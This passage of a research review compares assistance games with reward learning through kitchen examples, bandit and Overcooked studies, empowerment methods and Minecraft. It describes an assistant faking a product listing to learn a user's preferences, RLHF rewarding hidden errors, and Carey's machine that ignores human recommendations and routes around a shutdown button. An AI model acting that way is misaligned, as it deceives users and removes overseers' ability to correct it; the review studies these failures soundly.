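In another kitchen, the robot knows the human wants an apple pie, but some of the apples may have worms, and it doesn't know whether the human would want those in the compost or the rubbish. The assistant picks up the apples first and asks about the bins only if it finds worms. A reward learner has to decide, before it has seen an apple, whether to ask.

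Suppose the robot finds worms one time in five, and the two bins are equally likely to be right. Using the right bin gives a reward of 10, using the wrong one gives −10, and asking a question subtracts 1. Asking at the start gives an expected reward of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Asking only after finding worms gives 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8, because the robot doesn't need to ask the other four times out of five.

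Many reward learners would not even make the first of these calculations. For example, the method in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects feedback by information gain, which gives the question about the bins the same value whether or not there are any worms.

### Learning from what the human does anyway

In the third kitchen, the assistant can't ask questions. The human wants either a cake or a pie and starts making it. The assistant works out which one from the human's first moves, then helps with the rest.

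A reward learner could draw the same inference from the same moves, but it would have to treat them as a separate demonstration. The human would bake one dessert alone, and the robot would help only with the next one. An assistant learns from the human's moves and helps with the same dessert, so teaching it takes no extra work.

Of the three behaviours, this one has the most support outside the kitchen, from real users of the doorman game. It also depends most on the human model, because an ordinary action is usually weaker evidence than an answer, and the robot has to act on that evidence while the human is still working.

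### A reward learner that asks as it goes

Real reward learners often don't separate learning the reward from acting on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a learner can send queries to the human independently of its training cycle. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job* (2025), a robot learns from a human while the two complete a series of tasks, and it must weigh the value of each query across all of them. Some work does separate the two phases. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes automation as a popular baseline and says that earlier work proposed eliciting the reward first when none was available. But an argument against only this strict two-phase version would not settle much about reward learning in general.

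The pie and the wormy apples are simple enough to check by hand. Compare four robots:

1. One asks whatever is worth asking at the start and then acts.
2. One asks whenever an answer is worth more than the question costs, and otherwise acts on its current best estimate.
3. One asks only when its next move depends on the answer, and then waits until it gets one.
4. One is a full assistant, which plans for the answers it might get later.

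In the pie problem, the human wants apple pie with probability 0.6 and blueberry pie otherwise. The stakes are the same as before, so a guess is worth 2 and a correct pie after one question is worth 9. In the last column, the human has only a 30% chance of still being present when the robot finds worms.

| Robot | Pie, human back at step 4 | Pie, human out all evening | Worms, human stays | Worms, human likely to leave |
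|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first, then acts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks whenever an answer is worth its cost | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks only when the next move depends on it | 9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| Full assistant | 9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

Interleaving alone doesn't help the second robot, which makes the dough, judges apple the better choice and adds the apples before the human gets home. In the worm problem, it asks at the start because an answer adds 2 to its expected reward and asking subtracts 1, without considering that it could ask later. The third robot follows a crude rule that needs no planning. It matches the full assistant in two of the four cases but does badly when the human is unavailable at the time it needs an answer. The assistant avoids both robots' mistakes because it compares asking now with asking later. With these numbers, it should delay the question only if the human is at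 least 56% likely to remain available.

A reward learner can close the gap only by planning around evidence it doesn't have yet, which effectively makes it an assistant. The kitchens therefore test planning. The practical case for assistance depends on how much the extra planning improves results over a simple rule about when to ask, and hand-built kitchens can't measure that. Larger experiments don't settle the question either, because the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues has no assistant trained with RLHF for comparison.

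### When a helpful assistant hides information

Both players in these kitchens can see everything relevant except the human's goal. Emmons and colleagues study assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. They say that an assistant *interferes* with the human's observations if it takes an action that leaves the human with strictly less information than another action with the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward. More information never hurts a rational person deciding alone, but they find three reasons for an assistant to interfere even when it wants exactly what the human wants.

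The assistant may know something it has no way to say. In one example, a programmer lists the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with the programmer's other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the versions that won't work, so that the programmer can pick any that remain.

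Considered alone, each removal destroys information, but a programmer who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy. They also prove that the assistant never needs to remove anything if it has no private information or can send the human unlimited messages. They don't think messages solve the problem in practice, because reading them takes time and people can misunderstand them.

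The second, more troubling reason is that an assistant can learn more about a user's preferences by misleading her. For example, a user might have to choose between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is optimised for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both machines are the ordinary kind, so the assistant would learn only which brand she likes from her choice. If it makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it can learn which kind of machine she prefers, which matters more when it schedules her next job.

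Most people would call the fake listing a lie. It follows from letting one policy both learn and act, since the assistant accepts a small loss for the user now to serve her better later. The incentive goes away if the user can tell the assistant what she prefers, or if the two have agreed on a code. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be cumbersome when there are many decisions. But an openly hypothetical question ("if one of these had graphics chips, would you take it?") would get the same information as the fake listing.

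The third reason is that people make mistakes. For example, a user might be choosing between two settings for a command, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average. A user who reads the manual compares 1 with 0 half the time and chooses wrongly in more than a quarter of those cases, so the average falls to 3.86. The assistant should therefore offer the summary.

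This result depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula, which assumes that people choose more carelessly when they know that little is at stake. The formula also leaves out the effort of reading a manual, which is the more obvious reason to prefer a summary. The direction of the result depends on β too, and at β = 0.5 the manual does better than the summary, by 3.71 to 3.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that some game with this incentive exists for every β, but an assistant that misjudges a person's β in a particular game could hide the wrong information.

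Emmons and colleagues also simulated the trade-off. A simulated human picks one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers. The human sees one of the numbers, the assistant sees the other for some of the products, and the assistant can hide products from the human. When the human chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five, which effectively makes the choice for the human. As the human becomes more rational, hiding products does more harm, because it keeps the human from using what they know. An assistant with no private information gains nothing by hiding products. Emmons and colleagues list tests with human subjects as future work.

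These results don't show that reward learning is more honest. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't, so a user who can't tell should not run one, and earns 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own errors. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues had shown that RLHF can reward a machine for hiding its errors.

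### When the assistant's model is wrong

An assistant that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to accept correction, because a human who reaches for the off switch probably knows something the assistant doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in 2017, and it is one of the main reasons assistance games appeal to AI safety researchers. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the theorem depends on the assistant having the right model of the reward.

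His smallest example has a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action, and the machine decides what to do. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

A faulty machine believes that the risky action earns either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. It still updates its belief about θ in response to the recommendation, but no belief about θ could change its decision. A faulty machine and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, with a loss of 50, which lowers the game's average value by 2.5. Even if a sound machine always does the right thing, the average is about −1.05.

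Adding a shutdown instruction worth 0 doesn't help, since the faulty machine treats it as just more evidence about θ. Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey that instruction. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine goes the wrong way. This yields 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

The override also fails if the machine can reach its goal by a route that avoids the point where the button works. The machine has an incentive to take that route because it expects the human to press the button by mistake now and then. Carey considers two fixes. If the machine gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gets nothing. If the reward exactly matches what it would have earned by continuing, it leaves the button alone only when avoiding the button would reduce its reward.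 It would still get rid of it if it could gain even slightly from using the button's parts.

Testing the model in advance has a similar weakness. Milli and colleagues propose that the machine follow orders for a trial period, then act on its own judgement only if its model has predicted those orders well. Carey imagines a machine that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. It predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action forever.

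A wrong prior does the same damage as a wrong reward function. If an assistant in the pie kitchen gives cherry a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the human does. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, puts Carey's lesson in terms of how the machine's uncertainty is specified. It is not enough for the machine to have some uncertainty if that uncertainty leaves out what has gone wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also use "incorrigibility" for the effect of their inference ceiling, a milder problem that can occur without a programming error.

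The theorem still holds for a correct model, but Carey replies that a shutdown button exists for when everything else has failed. He still thinks it quite feasible to use the assistance-game framework to describe a machine with a small, separately verified module that can override everything else. The machine would have no reason to remove this module and a slight reason to keep it.

The sign error would also ruin a reward learner, which would fit θ to the same faulty formula and then maximise the result. Carey's argument therefore counts against the claim that assistance makes machines safe to correct, but does little to change the comparison between the two approaches. If anything, it slightly favours reward learning, because designers can inspect the estimate when the learner stops before acting. An assistant that learns while it acts has no such pause unless someone builds one in.

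### What repeated play can guarantee

The robot in these kitchen environments also starts out knowing how the human will behave. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a human and an assistant who start without this knowledge and have to work out how to cooperate over many rounds. In each round, the human sees a new goal θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the goal and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1.

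The standard of comparison is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. There are M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) such pairs, where N is the number of goals and M_H and M_A are the numbers of human and assistant actions. Even ten goals with five actions on each side give about 30 billion pairs, so the researchers settle for a fraction α of the best total. Their α-assistance regret over T rounds is

α · max Σ r(π_H*, π_A*; θ_t) − Σ r(π_H,t, π_A,t; θ_t),

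where both sums run over the T rounds. They give efficient algorithms for which this regret grows more slowly than T when α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The average reward per round therefore ends up at no less than about 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

An assistant policy is a list with one response for each human action. A human who knows the list will choose the action whose response suits the current goal. Adding another useful response helps less when the list already serves most goals. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and there are good approximate methods for maximising them.

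The same structure explains why 63% is the limit. Suppose the human's action is only a signal, with two possible signals and six equally likely goals. Dish X satisfies goals 1 to 3, dish Y satisfies goals 4 to 6, and dish Z satisfies goals 2 to 5. Using one signal for X and the other for Y satisfies every goal. A planner that starts with the single best dish takes Z, and can then add only one more goal, for five out of six. Choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible is a hard problem called maximum coverage, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any instance of it can be written as an assistance game. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) in every game. Like the PSPACE result of Fern and colleagues, this limit applies to the worst case, and the exact methods of Malik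 and colleagues still work in small kitchens.

The human and the assistant can reach the guarantee without a common planner. Each round, the human works out what a planner in charge of both players would do, given all the goals so far, and plays the human's half of that plan. The plan changes rarely, so the assistant has time to find good responses by trial and error. The shortfall in average reward shrinks with the number of rounds, T, in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new plan through a string of actions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

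These results assume that the sequence of goals is fixed before play starts. The guarantee no longer holds if an opponent can choose each goal after studying the pair's past behaviour. Suppose there are three goals and two signals, with a reward of 1 when the assistant names the right goal. In hindsight, some pair of strategies would have been right at least two thirds of the time, but the opponent can keep the learners from being right more than half the time. They therefore score at least a sixth of a point per round less than that pair, however long they play. Real people do change what they want in response to what an assistant does, but seldom to confuse it.

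The assistant in this model has no prior over goals and no human model, so the kind of mistake Carey describes cannot arise. But it sees the reward after every round, unlike the kitchen assistants, and the human has to run a demanding optimisation algorithm. There is no guarantee for a person who just picks a favourite each time. The model also gives the human a new goal in every round and ends the round after one action from each player. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long task with a single fixed goal, which a kitchen robot faces when it has the dough ready and nobody is home to ask about the filling.

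## Environments with biased, learning or inconsistent humans

Most of the assistants described so far knew how the human would behave under each goal. Real people make mistakes, follow habits and change their minds, so a surprising action may come from a different goal or from a mistake. How much the assistant should infer about the goal from that action depends on how often it expects mistakes.

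An assistant that expects too few mistakes can quickly become sure of the wrong goal. In the tea-and-coffee example, the human this time wants coffee but is distracted and acts with β = 0.5, so they reach for the kettle 38% of the time. Two assistants each start with a 0.3 probability that the human wants tea. One assumes the correct β, while the other assumes β = 3 and so expects a coffee drinker to reach for the kettle less than 5% of the time.

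| | Belief in tea, assuming β = 3 | Belief in tea, assuming β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After one reach for the kettle | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| After two reaches in a row | 0.99 | 0.54 |

Two reaches in a row happen 14% of the time. If a correct choice earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and asking loses 1, an assistant should ask when its confidence in the human's goal is below 0.95. The first assistant therefore makes tea without asking, and the second one asks.

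Random slips cancel out over time. The distracted human still reaches for the grinder more often than the kettle, so even the first assistant would settle on coffee if it watched for long enough. A systematic bias can mislead an assistant however long it watches. If the kettle is closer, for example, coffee drinkers might reach for it 60% of the time and tea drinkers 90%. After six reaches for the kettle and four for the grinder, an assistant that assumes β = 1 gives tea a probability of 0.76, and it becomes more certain of tea as it keeps watching. An assistant that knows about the bias gives coffee a probability of 0.98 on the same evidence.

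An assistant can't always infer a person's habits along with their goal. Someone who reaches for the kettle every time may want tea, or may want coffee and be reaching for the kettle out of unbreakable habit. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone can't always separate a person's biases from their reward. It also cites a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that biases can make behaviour more informative about the reward if the observer models the biases correctly.

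### A human who is still learning what they like

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, drop the usual assumption that the human knows θ from the start. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, in which a player repeatedly chooses between several "arms", like the levers of slot machines, without knowing how well each one pays. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

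1. The human suggests an arm, based on the pulls and payouts so far.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the payouts.

The score is regret, which here means the payout of always pulling the best arm minus what the pair earned.

If the human already knows the arms' rewards and only occasionally makes mistakes, the robot can help simply by pulling the arm the human has suggested most often. The total regret then stays bounded however long the game lasts.

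The same rule can fail permanently with a human who is learning. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, which the human knows, and a new arm gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The human tries the new arm first and from then on suggests whichever arm has the better average. In one game out of five, the first pull gives nothing, so the human switches to the familiar arm. The robot follows the latest suggestion in a tie, so it switches too, and neither chooses the new arm again. They lose an average of 0.3 per round from then on. Chan and colleagues prove that such failures can occur whenever a robot of this kind assists a greedy learner.

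They also show that the robot can help under a weak condition, which is that the human suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other arm. The robot can then follow the most common suggestion, but sometimes pull each of the other arms so that the human sees more payouts. It does this less and less often but never stops, and the average regret per round falls to zero.

A human who does better alone does not necessarily do better with help. "Win-stay, lose-shift" is a crude strategy in which the human repeats an arm that has just given a reward and otherwise switches at random. Alone, this human keeps wasting pulls on bad arms. But the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last pull was rewarded, so it effectively sees all the rewards and can play as well as any bandit algorithm. In general, the robot needs the human's choices to carry enough information about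 which arm is best.

The experiments used four arms, 50 rounds and simulated humans with five learning strategies. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to assist humans using each strategy, then also paired the networks with humans using other strategies. The table shows how many points the robot added to the human's total.

| Human's learning strategy | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes a greedy learner with occasional random choices | Robot assumes the human already knows the best arm |
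|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with occasional random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

With help, the win-stay, lose-shift human's regret fell from roughly 7 to 3.5, while the Gittins human's rose from 3.2 to about 3.9, so the weaker player ended up slightly ahead. This reversal is partly due to imperfect training, because a robot can always avoid doing harm by copying the human's suggestions. The broader pattern across 12 strategies is more convincing. Humans whose first five choices revealed more about the best arm had lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82).

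The last column shows that treating a learner as someone who already knows what they want was worse than not helping in four cases out of five. In a separate test, the researchers inferred the payout rates from five of the human's choices. For three of the five strategies, assuming the human was an expert produced an estimate worse than the prior, so the observations made the robot's beliefs less accurate. A wrong model of learning was often better than none, and the simple greedy model helped every strategy that had room for improvement.

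In another version, the robot decides in each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human do it. The trained robot first tries all the arms so the human can see the reward from each, then watches what the human chooses, and finally pulls the arm the human seems to prefer. The robot skips the first stage if its model assumes the human has nothing to learn.

Chan has since become more critical of this work. Chan still thinks it matters that people often discover their preferences by experience, but worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. Chan also says that testing on real human data, even in a toy problem, would have made the paper much stronger. The experiments also avoid a major difficulty, because the researchers wrote the human learning strategies themselves and could train the robot on them directly.

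### Inferring biases along with goals

De Peuter and Kaski give the human a fixed goal but add a bias that the assistant doesn't know. The assistant assigns a probability to each combination of goal and bias. At each step it recommends an action, and the human decides whether to follow it. The assistant normally doesn't act on the world itself.

The human model has two stages. The human first picks an action a by the Boltzmann formula, then compares it with the recommended action a′ and switches with probability

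P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · [Q(a′) − Q(a)])).

A biased human may compute the action values Q from an inaccurate model of the problem. The rationality parameter for the second stage, β₂, can differ from the first stage's β, because comparing two options is easier than finding a good one.

In the first task, a simulated tourist chooses from 100 sights to plan a day trip of at most 12 hours. The tourist has tastes across 20 topics and some tolerance for admission prices. About half of the tourists have an anchoring bias, which makes them refuse to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

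A small calculation shows why modelling the bias helps. The assistant starts with independent probabilities of 0.5 that the tourist likes art and 0.5 that the tourist is anchored. An unanchored tourist accepts a gallery 90% of the time if they like art and 10% if they don't. The assistant recommends a distant gallery, and the tourist refuses. If the assistant ignores anchoring, its belief that the tourist likes art drops to 0.1. If it allows for anchoring, the belief drops only to 0.37, because an anchored tourist would have refused whether or not they liked art. The assistant then recommends a nearby gallery, and the tourist accepts. The assistant that allows for anchoring now puts the probability that the tourist likes art at 0.84 and that they are anchored at 0.85. The one that ignores anchoring returns to 0.5 for liking art. Recommendations can therefore give the assistant some of the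 information a question would, although this environment has no separate way to ask one.

To choose its advice, the assistant uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by simulating many possible continuations:

1. Draw one goal and one bias from the current belief.
2. Simulate how a human with that goal and bias would respond to a sequence of recommendations.
3. Score the result with that human's own reward function.
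4. Repeat with new draws, and recommend whatever has the best average.

The simulations include what the assistant would learn from each response, so the search can favour advice that helps the assistant tell which kind of human it is advising when knowing this would help later.

De Peuter and Kaski compared this assistant with automation baselines. One watches the human for a while, infers the reward and then takes over. Another asks the human to compare pairs of trips before it takes over. A third, called partial automation, acts by default but hands control back to the human when unsure. It represents the assistance-game approach of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues. All the methods that watched the human also inferred the human's biases.

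Across 75 simulated day trips, the advising assistant beat every baseline once the human had made 18 decisions. A version that could also change the trip directly was ahead after 8 decisions, but the human could not stop it from making a bad change. Assistants that assumed either that everyone was anchored or that nobody was fell behind the standard assistant after 11 decisions.

The second task was to manage stocks of three products over 50 steps. The simulated manager overestimated or underestimated demand, and the assistant had to infer by how much. The table shows average discounted reward over 20 runs.

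| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 123.7 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 |
| Infer the reward, then automate (best switching point) | 165.6 |
| Advice and automation | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Automation with the true reward function | 187.6 |

In a rare direct comparison, inferring the reward first did about as well as learning it while acting (partial automation), with standard errors of about 9 points on each. The advising assistant, which left the decisions to the human, did better. De Peuter and Kaski found that its estimates of the reward in the day-trip task were only slightly better than the others'. They think it led mostly because the human can ignore bad advice, whereas a bad action takes effect.

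Advice takes more effort from the human, who still has to make all 50 decisions. When the human made very few decisions, it was best to automate from the prior without consulting them. The simulated humans also followed the same choice rule that the assistant assumed, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that rule is wrong. A real person with an unexpected bias might accept bad advice.

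### Learning how people play Overcooked

Another option is to learn the human model from recordings of people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test this. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The environment tests whether an assistant can work with someone who doesn't play perfectly. It doesn't test goal inference or question-asking, because both cooks know the goal.

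Programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves have beaten experts at Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the program. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, and a program that has only played with copies of itself may rely on habits that people don't share.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchen layouts, with 12 to 17 usable games per layout. They split the recordings in half and trained a neural network on each half to predict the next human action, a method called behaviour cloning. They used the second clone in place of a human in tests. They trained an assistant with the first clone by reinforcement learning, which approximates a best response to that human model. For comparison, they trained one assistant with copies of itself and another with a varied population of programs.

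The two comparison assistants did very well with partners like themselves but struggled with the cloned human, often doing no better than an assistant that imitated people. The assistant trained with a clone did much better. A planner that computed nearly optimal moves worked well when it had the exact model of its partner. When it was given the other clone, a slightly wrong model, it got stuck in loops and did worse than the cruder learned policy.

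Sixty people recruited online then each played all five layouts with one assistant. The assistant trained with a clone scored significantly higher overall than the self-trained one (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). It was clearly ahead in three layouts and about level with the best alternative in the other two. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-trained assistant used only the top pot and stood waiting for it while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept walking in one direction and bumping into people until they gave way.

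The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the stubborn assistants, which the cloned human could not do. Simulations that leave out this ability can therefore exaggerate the benefit of a good human model. They also consider whether training with the clone may have helped only because its erratic behavior exposed the assistant to more situations. They think this unlikely, since the population-trained assistant also met a range of partners and still did badly, but they don't rule it out.

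Later work gives some support to the idea that variety matters. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four assistants. Only CoMeDi, which was designed to handle many conventions, scored higher than an expert human partner, and the margin was barely significant (p = 0.045). Studies still use Overcooked with real players. In *CooT* (2025), participants played with seven assistants in each of three layouts.

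*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) brings hidden preferences back into the game. A player who dislikes onions might fetch only tomatoes, even if onion soup is the better strategy. An assistant trained with partners who aim only for the highest score ignores this preference and adds onions to the tomatoes, which makes a worthless soup. This mistake is easy to miss in the original version, which has only one kind of soup. The paper proposes adding partners with unusual preferences to the training pool. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game combines imperfect human behaviour with a large set of hidden goals, and they compare eight human models for it.

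### Helping without inferring a goal

If goal inference is so fragile, an assistant might do better to give the human more control and let them pursue whatever goal they have. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, measure control by *empowerment*:

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s).

A is a sequence of human actions, S_T is the state T steps later, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the actions determine the outcome. The maximum runs over all the ways the human might choose actions. If each sequence always leads to a single state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the human can reach in T steps. Someone walled in on all sides has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and someone who can reach eight squares has log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

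In an illustration by Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening only B and C gives the person as much control as opening all four, and the robot doesn't need to know where the person wants to go.

The test used a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated human and a robot can move the blocks. The comparison robot inferred the goal from the human's moves, considering either two possible goals or every square on the grid. The table shows how often the human reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

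| Robot | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster and just as reliable when the list of goals was short and correct. It failed when the robot put a block on the true goal. The human then stopped next to the block, so the robot received no more evidence and the trial ran out of time. A real person would probably protest. The failures therefore reflect the fact that this human had no way to object as much as they reflect a weakness of goal inference. A robot that planned around its own uncertainty would also have a reason not to cover squares that might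 be the goal.

Du and colleagues then tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It couldn't see the flags, but it remembered the player's last 20 inputs. One version learned from whether the craft landed successfully. The other also received a small bonus for positions from which random actions led to widely different places. This bonus stood in for empowerment, which takes more compute to calculate. The bonus raised successful landings from 17% to 33% (p < 0.0001). Players said the copilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced their control of the side thrusters.

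This is good evidence that the bonus helps, but not that an assistant can do without goals, because both copilots earned reward in training for landing at the player's actual site and neither was a dedicated goal-inference system. Players also rated their control higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

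Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a different measure called *effective empowerment*:

E(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · I(a_H,t; s⁺ | s_t) ],

where s⁺ is a state some random number of steps in the future. This measures how much the human's actual choices affect what happens, instead of how much influence they could have. Opening a route that the human never uses adds nothing. The method also estimates the mutual information with neural networks, so it can handle larger environments than counting reachable states can.

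Myers and colleagues prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e) · J̄,

where J̄ is the average reward of a Boltzmann-rational human over all possible goals. More effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for average reward. But the proof assumes that the human can reach every state and that goals are spread evenly over all of them. Most people have no interest in most of the states they could bring about, and an average over goals guarantees nothing for the person in front of the assistant.

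In the grid with two blocks, the new method and the one from Du and colleagues did about equally well. With more blocks, the new method did better, and the older one did worse than a robot moving at random. Myers and colleagues also tested both methods in Overcooked, where the partner was a model trained to imitate human players.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Method from Du and colleagues | Random actions |
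|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without human participants, effective empowerment performed best in all three layouts. The reward-inference baseline was no better than random actions in two layouts and only marginally better in the third, so beating it is little evidence of how well good goal inference could do.

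Empowerment is a misleading objective when a person's goal requires giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child. A child would limit where the family can go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one. The pie kitchen has the same problem. Plain dough leaves every filling available, so an assistant that only tried to keep options open would have no reason to add the apples, even after the human asked for apple pie. Myers and colleagues also assume a single human. With several people, someone has to decide whose control to increase, and increasing one person's control can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies this conflict.

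Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. They argue that clarifying questions interrupt people's work, so their assistant instead learns to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To create training examples, they cut off human-written programs at random points. A language model then estimates the probability of each following piece of text, and the training example is the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.90, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

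In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline (p = 0.015). The assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With another language model playing the programmer, the assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with the strongest baseline. The results suggest that stopping can be a useful alternative to asking or guessing. The assistant may still infer the goal to some extent, because a language model predicts the next line from the program so far, which is evidence of what the programmer is trying to write.

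Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game, in which the human's control stands in for the unknown reward. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) separates the two more sharply, with a method that considers the goals a human might have but forms no belief about which one they actually have. The paper's reasons are that people's goals change and that behaviour may not identify them. The method still needs a model of how people behave under each possible goal. Such an assistant can't become sure of the wrong goal, but if its model assumes people are more rational than they are, it can overestimate what they can do with the options it gives them.

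## The Minecraft Building Assistance Game and the algorithm that plays it

Empowerment methods avoid goal inference, which tends to fail when the list of possible goals is long or leaves out the right one. Laidlaw and colleagues built the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) to test whether inference could work with far more goals than any program could list. It adapts Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The human sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the blueprint.

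### A house only the human can see

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At every step, each of the two players waits, moves one location in any of six directions, places a block or breaks one.

Laidlaw and colleagues count more than 20,000 possible actions. With 1,100 locations, a player has 11,000 ways to place a block, 1,100 ways to break one and seven ways to move or wait. The total exceeds 20,000 only if it includes the 11,000 ways to hand a block to the other player, which are only useful in a variant where players gather their own materials. The experiments give both players unlimited blocks, which the researchers consider harder for an assistant because it can't help just by fetching supplies. Few of these actions are available at any moment, because players can only reach nearby locations and can't break air.

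The houses come from CraftAssist, a project on Minecraft assistants that players can talk to. The project had asked people to build any house they liked. In MBAG every house needs a gap of one block on all sides, so it can fill at most 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 locations. The researchers shrank houses that were up to twice the allowed size. They kept the training and test houses separate, so they always evaluate an assistant on houses that weren't used to train it.

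Laidlaw and colleagues count about 10^400 possible goals. (Filling 576 locations with ten block types in every possible way would give 10^576.) How hard a house is to guess also depends on its structure. Most arrangements of blocks look nothing like a house, and in a real house a few blocks of wall reveal a good deal about the rest. The researchers wanted this combination of complexity and structure because they think human preferences have it too.

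They also wanted some kinds of help to require more knowledge of the goal than others. Almost any house needs its foundation dug out, so this task is like making dough in the pie kitchen. Final decorations depend on details the assistant can learn only from the human.

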